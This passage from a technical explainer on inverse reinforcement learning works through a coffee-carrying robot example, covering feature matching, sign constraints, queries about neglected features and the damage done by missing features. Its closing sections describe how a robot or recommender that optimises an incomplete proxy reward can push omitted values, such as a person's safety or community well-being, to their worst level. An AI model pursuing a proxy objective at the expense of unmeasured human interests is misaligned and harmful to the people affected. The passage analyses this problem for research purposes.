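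This produces a single policy instead of a mixture, which picks one of several policies at random at the start. Averaging the x values of the policies in any mixture, including Abbeel and Ng's, also produces a single policy with the same value as the mixture.

The linear program was also faster. On grids with an optimal demonstrator, Syed and colleagues measured the time each method took to reach 95% of the demonstrator's value. The table uses the faster version of multiplicative weights.

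| Grid | Features | Multiplicative weights | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24 | 64 | 10 s | 1.6 s |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 1,402 s | 11 s |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,470 s | 589 s |

The linear program did worse when the demonstrators were poor. Syed and colleagues built three drivers, each excellent on one feature and mediocre on the others, and averaged the value of each policy over 10,000 random sets of weights.

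| What the demonstrator did well | Demonstrator | Linear program | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding cars | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both methods have the same guarantee, but the linear program maximises only the smallest gain. With the clumsy cup demonstration, a coin toss between B and D gains 1 on every feature, so it is a valid solution, even though always taking B is as good on two features and better on the third. A designer could fix this by running a second linear program that holds the smallest gain at its best value and maximises the sum of the gains. In this case it would return B.

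Syed suspects that multiplicative weights does better because it tends towards a lexicographic solution, which maximises the smallest gain, then the second smallest, and so on. He proved that it tends towards this solution under certain conditions.

The results of both methods depend on the units in which features are measured. Suppose a sensor counts laptop exposure three times per step, so the clumsy demonstrator's total becomes 3 and A's becomes 9. Routes B and C now gain 3 on the laptop feature, and the learner can give up some of that gain. Its best mixture takes A about 13% of the time, so measuring laptop exposure in larger numbers makes the robot carry coffee over the laptop more often. Syed proved that a lexicographic solution stays optimal if the features tied for the smallest gain change units together and their gain remains the smallest. Tripling the laptop counts violates the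 second condition.

### Non-negative costs in studies of movement

Researchers who study human movement routinely require the weights to be non-negative. Their version of inverse reinforcement learning, inverse optimal control, explains a movement as the one that minimises a weighted sum of costs, such as squared acceleration or squared torque. A negative weight on squared acceleration would mean that the person prefers larger accelerations.

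*Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) fitted seven such costs to recordings of 15 people reaching for a bar. Each update can only lower a weight by less than its current value, so the weights stay positive. The weights could also change during the movement, and acceleration mattered most near the beginning and end. The average error in the predicted joint angles was 9.6 degrees, compared with 15.4 for an earlier fit with constant weights. The main change was to let the weights vary over time, so the improvement can't be credited to keeping them positive.

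When every cost is convex, or bowl-shaped, a sum of the costs with non-negative weights is also convex, so any movement that no small change can improve is the best one overall. A negative weight could remove this guarantee by making the sum non-convex. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, use the guarantee to check with a linear program whether any weights explain an observed movement, which also helps to reveal missing costs. The guarantee doesn't extend to realistic arm models, because their nonlinear dynamics make the set of possible movements non-convex.

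Fitted weights can be unreliable even when their signs are correct. A popular fast method picks the weights that come closest to satisfying the mathematical conditions for an optimal movement. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) report in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* that even very slight measurement noise can completely change the weights this method picks. They recommend minimising the distance between the predicted and measured movements instead. Their way of doing this gave the same results as the traditional way and was 15 times faster in simulation.

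### Known directions without straight lines

A designer may know that getting closer to the laptop is never good but not know how fast the penalty should grow. The reward is then monotone in distance from the laptop, meaning it never falls as that distance increases.

For a single feature, the designer can keep the linear form by using overlapping indicators, such as "closer than 1", "closer than 2" and "closer than 3", each with a non-positive weight. With weights of −1, the penalty is 3, 2, 1 and 0 at distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3, which matches the capped penalty. Other non-positive weights make the steps steeper or flatter, but the penalty never grows as the cup moves away.

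Monotone neural networks can also handle interactions. They come from general machine learning, but a learner could use one in place of the weighted sum. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (2026) describes a simple design, the min-max network, which computes

min over k of max over j of ( w_kj·x + b_kj )

and never decreases in any input as long as every entry of every w_kj is non-negative. Let l and p equal 1 when a step is above the laptop and close to the person. With the earlier penalties of 1 for an ordinary step, 2 for a step with one problem and 6 for a step with both, the reward is

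min( −1 − l − p, 2 − 4l − 4p )

This is a min-max network with −l and −p as inputs, so it doesn't need a separate feature for the interaction.

The most obvious design can't represent this reward. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as an ordinary network with non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease. With the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the network is always convex, so each further improvement must be worth at least as much as the last. In this reward, though, removing one of the two problems from the worst step gains 4 points, and then removing the other gains only 1. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) credits Runje and Shankaranarayana with removing this restriction in 2023 by mixing activations that level off with ones that don't.

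*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) warns that monotone networks either lose flexibility or are hard to train. A designer could instead penalise an ordinary network when its output moves in the wrong direction as a feature increases, but this enforces the correct direction only near the training data, so a robot in a rearranged room could still find a spot where moving closer to the laptop raises its reward.

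A nonlinear reward also makes it harder to compare routes. Under the penalties above, a six-step route with both problems on the same step loses 11 points. A seven-step route with the two problems on separate steps loses only 9, even though each of its feature totals is at least as high. A learner therefore can't conclude that one route is better than another just because its feature totals are no higher.

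### When the designer has the sign wrong

Suppose the designer wrongly assumes that the person likes having the cup nearby, and the demonstrator shows B. Under the assumed signs, D looks as good as B on length and laptop exposure and better on person exposure. The linear program could therefore return D, whose true total of −10 is four points below the demonstrator's. Feature matching would return B. The guarantee of doing at least as well as the demonstrator depends on the signs being right.

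Some features have no correct sign. Drivers generally prefer a moderate speed, but the speed feature in the highway experiment always rewards going faster. A feature that measures the gap from a target speed has a clear sign, but if the target is 25 metres per second and the driver prefers 20, the learner treats driving at 20 as a mistake.

The designer could use speed and squared speed instead, with a non-negative weight on the first and a non-positive weight on the second. To do at least as well as the demonstrator on both features, the learner needs an average speed at least as high and an average squared speed no higher. If the demonstrator drives at a steady 20, the learner must also drive at a steady 20. If the demonstrator spends half the time at 10 and half at 30, the average speed is 20 and the average squared speed is 500, so the learner can drive smoothly at any steady speed from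 20 to 22.4 without knowing the preferred speed.

### Features whose sign nobody knows

When it isn't known whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire include both the feature and its negative. A positive weight on the negative copy has the same effect as a negative weight on the original, so the feature's sign doesn't need to be known in advance. This at most doubles the number of features, which adds little to the number of rounds.

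Including a negative copy of a feature also removes the benefit of knowing the feature's sign. If the learner's total for the feature were higher than the demonstrator's, the adversary could put all the weight on the negative copy, and if it were lower, on the original. Either way the learner would do worse than by copying the demonstrator, so it has to match the demonstrator's total exactly. If the designer adds a negative copy of every feature, the learner goes back to copying all the demonstrator's totals, including those that reflect the demonstrator's faults.

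Syed therefore recommends doubling only the features whose sign is unknown. Suppose the designer of the cup robot doubles person exposure and sees the clumsy demonstration. The learner then has to keep person exposure at 3, which means taking D at least half the time. It does best on the other two features by splitting its trips evenly between C and D, which gives an average true total of −8.5. If the designer first found out that the person dislikes having the cup nearby, the multiplicative-weights mixture would raise the average to −6.7.

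## Asking people about features already in the set

A designer can ask someone whether they mind having hot coffee carried past them. Asking about every feature would be tiring, so the learner needs a way to tell which feature weights are still uncertain after the demonstrations.

### Not caring and not attending

Suppose the person showing the robot its route concentrates on keeping the trip short and the cup away from the laptop, and forgets about whoever is sitting in the room. They dislike person exposure as much as ever, but this has no effect on the routes they show. The usual Boltzmann-rational model can't represent this, because its single rationality coefficient applies to the whole reward. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own coefficient:

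P(route) ∝ exp( β₁w₁f₁ + β₂w₂f₂ + … + β_dw_df_d )

Here f_i is the route's total for feature i, and β_i measures how consistently the demonstrations reflect that feature. The table shows how often a person whose true weights are (−1, −1, −1) would take each route under different patterns of attention.

| Route | Attends to everything, β = (1, 1, 1) | Forgets the person, β = (1, 1, 0) | Thinks only of the person, β = (0, 0, 1) |
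|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21% | 7% | 46% |
| B | 57% | 20% | 46% |
| C | 21% | 53% | 6% |
| D | 1% | 20% | 1% |

A fully attentive demonstrator with weights of (−1, −1, 0) would produce exactly the same percentages as the demonstrator who forgets the person. The model multiplies each β by a weight, so we can infer only their product from behaviour. Ordinary maximum entropy fitting would return (−1, −1, 0) no matter how many of these demonstrations we gave it, and the robot would take route C instead of the better route B.

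In a more detailed model of attention, ignoring something can differ from not caring about it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates drivers on a small grid with traffic cones, parked cars and patches of ice. The ice has no penalty of its own, but it makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time, possibly into a parked car. A driver who ignores the ice plans as if this couldn't happen, and a learner that assumes the driver saw it might infer that the driver doesn't much mind crashing. The paper's learner, which already knew the reward, could estimate from behaviour alone how strongly each driver tended to ignore each kind of object, most accurately for cones, which matter little.

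### Finding neglected features from their variation

Merker and colleagues expect a feature's total to vary little between demonstrations if the person is controlling it, and more if they are neglecting it. In the cup example, the variance of person exposure is 0.79 for the fully attentive person and 1.84 for the one who forgets about it. But a variance is hard to interpret by itself. The attentive person's laptop exposure, for example, has a variance of 1.49 because route A has three steps above the laptop and the other routes have none.

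The method therefore simulates the variances to expect.

1. For every subset of the features, simulate a demonstrator who optimises those features and ignores the rest, and generate 20 demonstrations.
2. Draw ten of the 20 at random, compute the variance of each feature, and repeat this 500 times.
3. For each feature, fit one distribution to the variances from demonstrators who optimised it and another to those from demonstrators who ignored it.
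4. Find the set of neglected features that best explains the variances in the real demonstrations.

For each set, the last step multiplies together the probabilities of the separate variances and a prior probability. The prior comes from a language model that classifies each feature by whether a typical person would consider it necessary for the task. The method drops the features classified as unnecessary, because people vary in those anyway and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets.

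Multiplying the probabilities treats the features as independent, an assumption that Merker and colleagues acknowledge is often wrong. In the cup example, someone who forgets about the person takes route A less often, so the variance of laptop exposure falls from 1.49 to 0.60 even though they pay the same attention to the laptop.

The test also misses some of the ambiguity that the choice of B leaves. If a person always takes B, every feature has zero variance, which looks like perfect attention, but their choices don't even show whether the weight on length is positive or negative. If every route passes through exactly one doorway, the number of doorways has zero variance whether or not the person cares about it.

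An earlier method, *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023), relies on a person to notice that the robot has failed and demonstrate the task once. It then looks for the smallest change to the scene, such as a different object colour, that would make the robot act more like the person. This can reveal what caused the failure, but the method can only be used after someone has seen the robot fail.

### Asking for new demonstrations

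Once the method identifies a neglected feature, the robot names it in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". It then asks for a few more demonstrations that focus on that feature.

The learner fits a single set of weights to the old and new demonstrations but assumes that the demonstrator attended to different features in each set. For the old demonstrations, it gives the neglected feature a low β and the other features a high one. For the new ones, it does the opposite. Suppose the demonstrator in the cup example takes the instruction literally and thinks only about person exposure. With enough demonstrations, the old ones determine the weights on length and the laptop, the new ones determine the weight on person exposure, and the learner recovers (−1, −1, −1). If it pooled equal numbers of both and used one β for all features and demonstrations,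 it would get about (−0.48, −0.39, −0.29), which makes a unit of person exposure only 60% as bad as a unit of length.

The correction depends on the assumed values of β. If the instruction made the person twice as careful about person exposure as they had been about length, a learner that assumed equal care would set the weight on person exposure to −2. Merker and colleagues chose their high and low values by testing them on simulated people.

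They evaluated the whole method in a simulation of a robot arm carrying a coffee cup across a table. The features were the distances to a laptop and a person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup was. Each simulated person gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two features, followed by up to five targeted ones. When one feature was neglected, asking about the features that the variance test picked out recovered the reward faster than asking about random ones. The gain varied more when two features were neglected. Neglecting height did little harm, because trajectories that were good on the other three features tended to be good on height too. The simulated people followed the same model of attention that the learner assumed, so the result doesn't show how well the model describes real people.

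### What happened with real demonstrators

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. Each person gave three new demonstrations for each task under each of three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot perform the task with its current reward, and after hearing which feature the robot was uncertain about. Merker and colleagues took the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest and measured their true reward relative to the range of true rewards in the test set. The table gives the average change after the new demonstrations.

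| Before the new demonstrations | Separate β for old and new | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | No | −0.018 |
| Watched the robot | No | −0.016 |
| Heard the feature's name | No | −0.017 |
| Heard the feature's name | Yes | +0.021 |

Hearing the name improved the reward only when the learner also changed its assumptions about attention. When Merker and colleagues applied the separate βs in all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer statistically significant. But a learner has little basis for those assumptions unless it has told the person what to focus on, and people who only watched the robot often misjudged which feature the robot had wrong.

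The gain was small, about 2% of the range. The study didn't test the detection step, because the robot always named the right feature. Participants also knew from the start that all four features mattered. The method has no separate step for asking whether the person cares about a feature at all, and Merker and colleagues suggest adding one.

People also interpreted the wording differently. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some demonstrated a safe working distance and others kept as far away as they could. When the robot asked about the distance to a person, the standard deviation of participants' average distances was 0.099, compared with 0.022 without guidance. Merker and colleagues suggest showing people a picture of the intended behaviour along with the feature's name.

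### Replacing demonstrations with comparisons

Someone who struggled to attend to a feature the first time may struggle again. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot therefore shows the person two trajectories and asks which they prefer. The Boltzmann-rational model also applies to these answers, except that the person chooses between two trajectories instead of among all possible ones.

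*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) had already combined demonstrations with comparisons. Its learner uses the demonstrations to form a belief, a probability for every possible weight vector, and updates it after each answer. If all features share one β, however, a learner given the forgetful cup carrier's demonstrations starts with a high probability that person exposure doesn't matter, and has to use its first questions to correct this.

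Merker and colleagues keep the procedure but change the starting belief, using the variance test and the language model to sort the features into three blocks.

| Block | Starting belief about the weights |
|---|---|
| Well demonstrated | The estimate from the demonstrations, with its uncertainty |
| Underspecified | Flat, so no value starts out more likely than another |
| Irrelevant | Centred on zero, more tightly if the language model is more confident |

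The learner then asks the question with the highest expected information gain, a criterion that Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proposed for this purpose:

gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer given w)

H is entropy. The first term is large when the learner can't predict the answer, and the second is small when the person would find it easy to answer, whatever their weights. Suppose the cup's learner assigns a probability of one half each to the weights (−1, −1, −1), under which person exposure matters, and (−1, −1, 0), under which it doesn't.

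| Question | Chance of choosing the first route if person exposure matters | Chance if it doesn't | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or D? | 95% | 27% | 0.41 |
| B or D? | 98% | 50% | 0.26 |
| B or C? | 73% | 27% | 0.16 |
| A or B? | 27% | 27% | 0 |

The best question to ask is "A or D?", although neither is the best route. An older criterion, volume removal, scores a question highest when the learner's average prediction is an even split, so "B or C?" would score higher. *Asking Easy Questions* proves that showing the same trajectory twice also gets the top score under volume removal, even though the answer can't reveal anything.

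Comparisons can only cover differences that the environment allows, so in the doorway example they reveal no more than demonstrations do. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by generating hypothetical environments, such as ones with different terrain or objects in different places. For each environment, it samples several plausible weight vectors, plans the best trajectory for each, and picks the most informative pair of trajectories. It then searches for the environment whose best pair is the most informative.

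### How much the edited belief helps

Merker and colleagues tested the edited belief in two simulated scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a utensil near a stove. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. Averaged over all 20 ways of neglecting one or two relevant features, the normalised reward was 13.0% higher than with the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

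Much of the improvement seems to come from discarding what the demonstrations wrongly implied about neglected features. A version that only pulled the irrelevant weights towards zero did better than the standard method but worse than the full one. But when the variance test flagged a well-demonstrated feature by mistake, the learner discarded a good estimate and did worse until people's answers replaced it.

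Another 12 people answered ten comparison questions for each task in the coffee scene. The questions were asked with and without the edited belief, and with and without a sentence naming the neglected feature. The edited belief and the sentence each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. The sentence also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. The demonstrations came from a simulated person, not the participants, and the learner knew which feature that simulated person had neglected.

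Merker and colleagues compared these results with the earlier study and found that answering questions was much less physically demanding than guiding the arm by hand (3.8 against 31.7 on the same scale). The difference in overall workload was not statistically significant.

### When naming the feature makes learning worse

In the simulations, naming the feature helped less. When the demonstrations had neglected one feature, the reward improved over the first few questions and then declined. With the standard starting belief, the learner did worse when the feature was named than when it was not, whether the demonstrations had neglected one feature or two.

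In the cup example, information about the trade-off between features is lost when someone considers only person exposure, because they prefer A to D if they dislike exposure at all. Someone who weighs all the features, with weights of −1 on the other two, prefers A only if a unit of person exposure lowers the reward by more than a quarter of a point.

Merker and colleagues also limit the norm of the weight vector to 1, so as the answers increase the weight on the named feature, the other weights have to shrink. If the weight on person exposure reaches −0.9, equal weights on length and the laptop can be no larger than 0.31 in magnitude. The robot then treats person exposure as about three times as bad as either of the others, even though the true weights are equal.

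The real participants may have benefited more than the simulated ones because real people find it hard to weigh every feature at once, which the simulated people could do without effort. Even so, one participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest adding features to the instruction as the learner becomes more certain about the first, but they haven't tested when to do so or whether changing the instruction confuses people.

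### Asking for the reason behind a choice

The learner can also ask why somebody prefers a trajectory. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, follow each comparison with a feature query, which asks which feature was most responsible for the preference. They assume that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward:

P(feature i) ∝ exp( β × |w_i × difference in feature i| )

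A and D differ by 2 in length, 3 in laptop exposure and 4 in person exposure. At β = 1, a person with the true weights would name person exposure 67% of the time, and a person who put no weight on it would name it 4% of the time. Naming it is therefore about 19 times as likely if it matters to the person. Choosing A over D is only 3.5 times as likely, so here the learner gets more information from the stated reason than from the choice.

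Ten people answered 20 questions of each kind about how a simulated car should drive. In new situations, they preferred the car trained with feature queries 74% of the time. In a pilot study, people compared trajectories more accurately when they had to give a reason, with an estimated β of 5.65 instead of 1.6. This may be partly because the algorithm picked pairs that differed in only a few features.

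Basu and colleagues also let people answer "I don't know". In one simulation, this raised the probability the learner assigned to weights close to the true ones from 0.6 to 0.8. But when the learner accounted for this option when choosing questions, the probability fell to 0.23. They suspected that the option interacted badly with volume removal, the method they used to choose questions.

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also uses what people leave out. People choose between two mushrooms, say which is better on individual features, and describe what mattered. The learner assumes anything they didn't mention was irrelevant to that choice. It then swaps the values of the unmentioned features between the two mushrooms and adds the result as a new comparison with the same answer.

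In a study with 36 people, this method produced more accurate rewards than comparisons alone, especially when few features mattered, without significantly increasing frustration. Asking about every feature without the verbal description took people longer and frustrated them more. But the researchers gave participants the reward functions to apply, so participants had less opportunity to overlook something they cared about.

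Assuming that unmentioned features don't matter can bring back the original confusion. Suppose a respondent prefers route A to route D and mentions only the person. Swapping the two routes' lengths creates one route with feature totals of (6, 3, 0) and another with (4, 0, 4), and the learner records a preference for the first. Their true rewards are −9 and −8, so the respondent would prefer the second.

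More recent results on reasons are mixed. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network on 350 comparisons in which people also ticked reasons from a list, such as safe clearance or a shorter path. At the higher of two weights on the learned reward, a simulated vehicle reached its goal safely 65% of the time with comparisons alone and 68% with reasons added. Penalising large or rapidly changing rewards instead of adding reasons raised the success rate to 82%, and doing both gave 73%.

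### Questions are limited to the candidate features

All of these methods assume that the right feature is already in the candidate set. If the person avoids route A because of its wet floor and the robot asks why they prefer B, laptop exposure is the only answer on the list that fits, and giving it would strengthen the robot's mistaken belief about the laptop. The variance test can't detect wetness either, because there is no column for it. A low value of a single β for all features can indicate that something is missing, and a language model can propose more candidates.

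A feature with a sensible name can also measure the wrong thing. When Merker and colleagues had a real robot arm carry a knife through a kitchen, their stove feature measured the arm's distance from the centre of the cooktop. The arm could pass close to the stove's edge while still some way from its centre, and asking people more questions about the feature's weight would not have corrected this.

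## What happens when a feature that matters is missing

A missing feature is something the demonstrator cares about that no weighted sum of the learner's features can express. The damage ranges from a small loss to a robot that prefers the opposite of what the demonstrator wants.

### When the features are almost right

Abbeel and Ng considered a true reward that lies slightly outside the feature span:

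R*(s) = w*·φ(s) + ε(s)

Abbeel and Ng (2004) state that when the features can't express part of the reward, their algorithm does worse than the demonstrator by at most O(‖ε‖∞), where ε(s) is the part they can't express in state s and ‖ε‖∞ is the largest absolute value of ε(s) in any state.

The O hides a factor that depends on the discount factor, which Syed and Schapire write out. They define the representation error ε_R as the largest per-state gap between the true reward and the closest reward in the span. Their guarantee allows for an extra loss of

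2ε_R/(1 − γ)

Over a whole trajectory, the part of the reward that the features can't express adds or subtracts at most ε_R(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε_R/(1 − γ). If the learner matches the demonstrator's feature expectations, their expected returns can differ only in this part. At worst the demonstrator gains the full amount and the learner loses it, so the gap is at most 2ε_R/(1 − γ).

With a representation error of 0.05 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the guarantee allows a loss of 10. If no reward exceeds 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 100, so a loss of 10 seems tolerable. More demonstrations and rounds of computation shrink other terms in the guarantee, but not the loss due to representation error.

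A policy reaches a total reward of 100 only by earning the maximum reward at every step. In a task where the best policy totals 8 and the worst totals 0, allowing a loss of 10 admits even the worst policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example of this kind. The agent's goal is worth a large reward M, but after each visit the agent must spend a very long time in a state worth nothing. Another state, useful only as a step towards the goal, has a true reward of −1. If a flawed reward function gives this intermediate state M/20, an error of only about a twentieth of the largest reward, the best policy under that function stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step.

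Large errors in feature weights can also be harmless. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) reports a test that fixed three weights at 1 when their true values were 8, 3 and 8. This did almost no harm because those three features varied very little in the data.

If the missing feature has a large weight, the bound usually excludes nothing. Suppose the designer in the cup example leaves out person exposure. An ordinary step has a true reward of −1 and a step close to the person has −2. Both have the same remaining features, one unit of length and no laptop exposure, so they must get the same reward. The best compromise is −1.5, which gives a representation error of 0.5. Routes B and D have six steps each, so the bound allows a loss of 2 × 6 × 0.5 = 6 points. The best and worst of the four routes are only 4 points apart, so the bound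 excludes none of them.

### Misreading the detour

Without person exposure, the learner has two columns to work with.

| Route | Length | Laptop exposure | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | −7 |
| B | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| C | 5 | 0 | −7 |
| D | 6 | 0 | −10 |

B and D now have the same feature values, although D is the route the demonstrator likes least. C is one step shorter than B and otherwise the same, so B can be a best route only if 6w₁ ≥ 5w₁, which means w₁ ≥ 0. The demonstrator took the extra step to avoid somebody, but any weights that explain the choice imply that they are indifferent to longer routes or prefer them. With all three features, the choice of B was consistent with either sign of w₁, but now it rules out the true, negative value.

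The error also affects the weight on laptop exposure. The shortest weight vector that puts B ahead of both A and C by 1 is (1, 0), which rewards long routes and gives laptop exposure no weight. A preference for long routes already explains why the person avoided A, so the learner does not penalise laptop exposure, even though it can measure that exposure.

A noisy demonstrator doesn't solve this problem. In the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, a learner with all three features recovers the weights (−1, −1, −1) from unlimited demonstrations. Without the person-exposure feature, maximum entropy fitting converges to (0.325, 0.108), which rewards the robot both for walking and for holding coffee over laptops.

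| Route | Demonstrator's choices | Choices under the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 21% | 21% |
| B | 57% | 29% |
| C | 21% | 21% |
| D | 1% | 29% |

The fitted model reproduces the demonstrator's average length and laptop exposure exactly, so the gradient is zero and the fit looks successful by its own criterion. If the designer requires both weights to be non-positive, they become 0 and −0.08. B, C and D then tie, and the robot may still take D.

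In regression, statisticians call the same problem omitted variable bias. For linear models, *Long Story Short* (2021) describes it as the difference between a coefficient in a "short" regression that leaves a variable out and its value in a "long" one that includes the variable. The difference equals the omitted variable's coefficient in the long regression times the slope from regressing the omitted variable on the included ones.

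If the learner were given the four true totals and fitted them by least squares using only length and laptop exposure, it would get weights of −1.35 and −0.53 instead of −1 and −1. The length weight is too negative because D is both long and close to the person, so it includes some of the penalty for person exposure. The laptop weight is not negative enough because the only route above the laptop avoids the person completely. Both signs are right here, whereas the learner that saw only choices got both wrong, so the direction of the distortion depends on the kind of data as well as on the missing feature.

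Sometimes another feature can stand in for the missing one. If the person always sits at the laptop, and the cup is close to the person exactly when it is above the laptop, a weight of −2 on laptop exposure can penalize both. The robot then behaves as intended until the person moves to the sofa, where the reward no longer penalizes holding the cup close to them.

### Teaching risk

The harm also depends on how much of the true reward the learner can't see. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure this with a quantity they call teaching risk. They assume that the true reward is linear in a full feature vector φ(s), and that the learner observes only A^L φ(s), where A^L is a matrix that represents the learner's view. For the cup without person exposure,

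A^L = [ 1 0 0 ]
  [ 0 1 0 ]

The matrix can also combine features. A sensor that reported only the sum of laptop and person exposure would have the row (0, 1, 1).

The kernel of the matrix is the set of vectors v for which A^L v = 0, or in other words the feature differences that the learner can't detect. For the cup, these are the differences in person exposure alone. With the true weights w* scaled to length 1, the teaching risk is

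ρ = max of w*·v, over all v in the kernel with length at most 1

The teaching risk is the length of the projection of the true reward weights w*, scaled to unit length, onto the kernel of the learner's feature map. It is 0 if the learner's features can express the whole reward and 1 if they miss all of it. In the cup example, the scaled weights are (−1, −1, −1)/√3, so dropping person exposure gives a teaching risk of 1/√3, or about 0.58.

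If the learner's policy π_L matches the teacher's policy π_T exactly on everything the learner can see, any remaining difference lies in the kernel. Therefore

|w*·(μ(π_T) − μ(π_L))| ≤ ρ × ‖μ(π_T) − μ(π_L)‖

Suppose the demonstrator shows route B and the robot takes route D. The routes' feature totals differ by 4 units of person exposure, so the bound is 4/√3, or 2.31. Their true totals differ by 4 points, which is also 2.31 when divided by √3. The bound is exact because the routes differ only in person exposure, the feature missing from the learner's set.

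A learner usually matches the teacher only approximately. Haug and colleagues prove that if the difference in the learner's view is less than ε, the gap in true value is less than

ε/σ(A^L) + ρ × diam

Here diam is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ(A^L) is the smallest factor by which the matrix scales a vector perpendicular to the kernel. If the matrix only selects some of the features, σ is 1. The proof separates the difference between the two policies' feature expectations into a part inside the kernel and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part is shorter than ε/σ, so it changes the value by less than ε/σ, because w* has length 1. The part inside the kernel has length at most diam and changes the value by at most ρ per unit of length.

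This general version is much looser. The two most distant routes, A and D, are 5.39 apart, so the second term is 3.11 even with perfect matching. That is more than the largest gap between any two routes. The theorem uses the distance between A and D even though the learner would never confuse them, since they differ in length and laptop exposure.

The units also affect teaching risk. Counting person exposure in half-steps would double the distance between B and D, which would lower the teaching risk from 0.58 to 0.33 without making the robot any safer. Calculating teaching risk also requires the true weights, so a designer who is worried about a feature that nobody has thought of can't do it. A teacher who knows the reward and the learner's features can, and Haug and colleagues use teaching risk to choose which feature to teach next.

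The experiments used grids of 20 by 20 cells with 100 features, Abbeel and Ng's projection method, and random matrices with between 1 and 100 rows. The learners' performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. But many learners did well even when the risk was fairly high, especially when there was little discounting. With little discounting, a learner only has to find some rewarding place, however far away, so it can overlook others and still do well.

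### When a worse demonstration teaches better

An optimal demonstration isn't always the best one for a learner with a missing feature. Haug and colleagues give an example with five cells in a row, whose rewards are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 before scaling. The agent starts in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at each step. The learner can see only whether the agent is in the middle cell. That cell has a reward of 0, so the teaching risk is 1.

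The optimal policy goes to the right-hand end and then alternates between the last two cells. Its mirror image, which goes to the left-hand end, visits the middle cell equally often, so the learner could match the demonstration with either. A suboptimal demonstrator goes to the middle and then alternates between the third and fourth cells. This policy also has a mirror image, but a less harmful one. With γ = 0.9, the values are as follows.

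| Demonstration | Learner copies it | Learner picks the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the right-hand end | 6.2 | −6.2 |
| Stay near the middle | 2.1 | −2.1 |

The suboptimal demonstration is better for teaching only in that its worst outcome is less bad. A learner that chose between the matching policies with equal probability would average zero in both cases.

The cup gives a stronger example. Only route C has five steps and no laptop exposure, so a robot that is shown C and matches the features it can detect has to take C, for a true total of −7. A robot that is shown B may take B or D, which averages −8 if it picks between them at random. A demonstrator who knew that the robot couldn't detect people would therefore do better to show it C, which carries the cup past the person for two steps, than B, which avoids them, but most demonstrators don't know what the robot's features leave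 out.

A missing feature can also make the best behaviour look like a mistake. Haug and colleagues prove that if the teaching risk is above zero and the set of possible feature expectations has a smooth boundary, the truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. This is because each point on a smooth boundary is best for only one direction of the weights, and here the learner cannot express that direction. In the cup example, the set is instead a tetrahedron with the four routes at its corners. Each corner is best for a whole cone of directions, some of which the learner can express, so B still looks optimal and the learner sees no sign that a feature is missing.

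### Optimising a reward that leaves something out

Feature matching keeps the robot's behavior close to the demonstrator's on the features the learner has. That constraint no longer applies when the robot plans with its learned reward in a new environment. Suppose the learner somehow got the weights on length and laptop exposure right, at −1 each, but still had no feature for the person. It would give route C a total of −5 and prefer it to B, although C's true total is −7. If a better planner found a four-step route that stays close to the person throughout, the robot would take it, with a learned total of −4 and a true total of −8. Each route the planner prefers to the last raises the learned total by one point and lowers the true total by one.

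Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study when this kind of loss is unavoidable. In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. The robot maximises a proxy that rises with only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so the robot eventually has to give up some of one attribute to get more of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

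"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy reward is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

In an example of the model, a system recommends content, and its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is the hardest. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. The table shows one possible path, on which no attribute can fall below zero.

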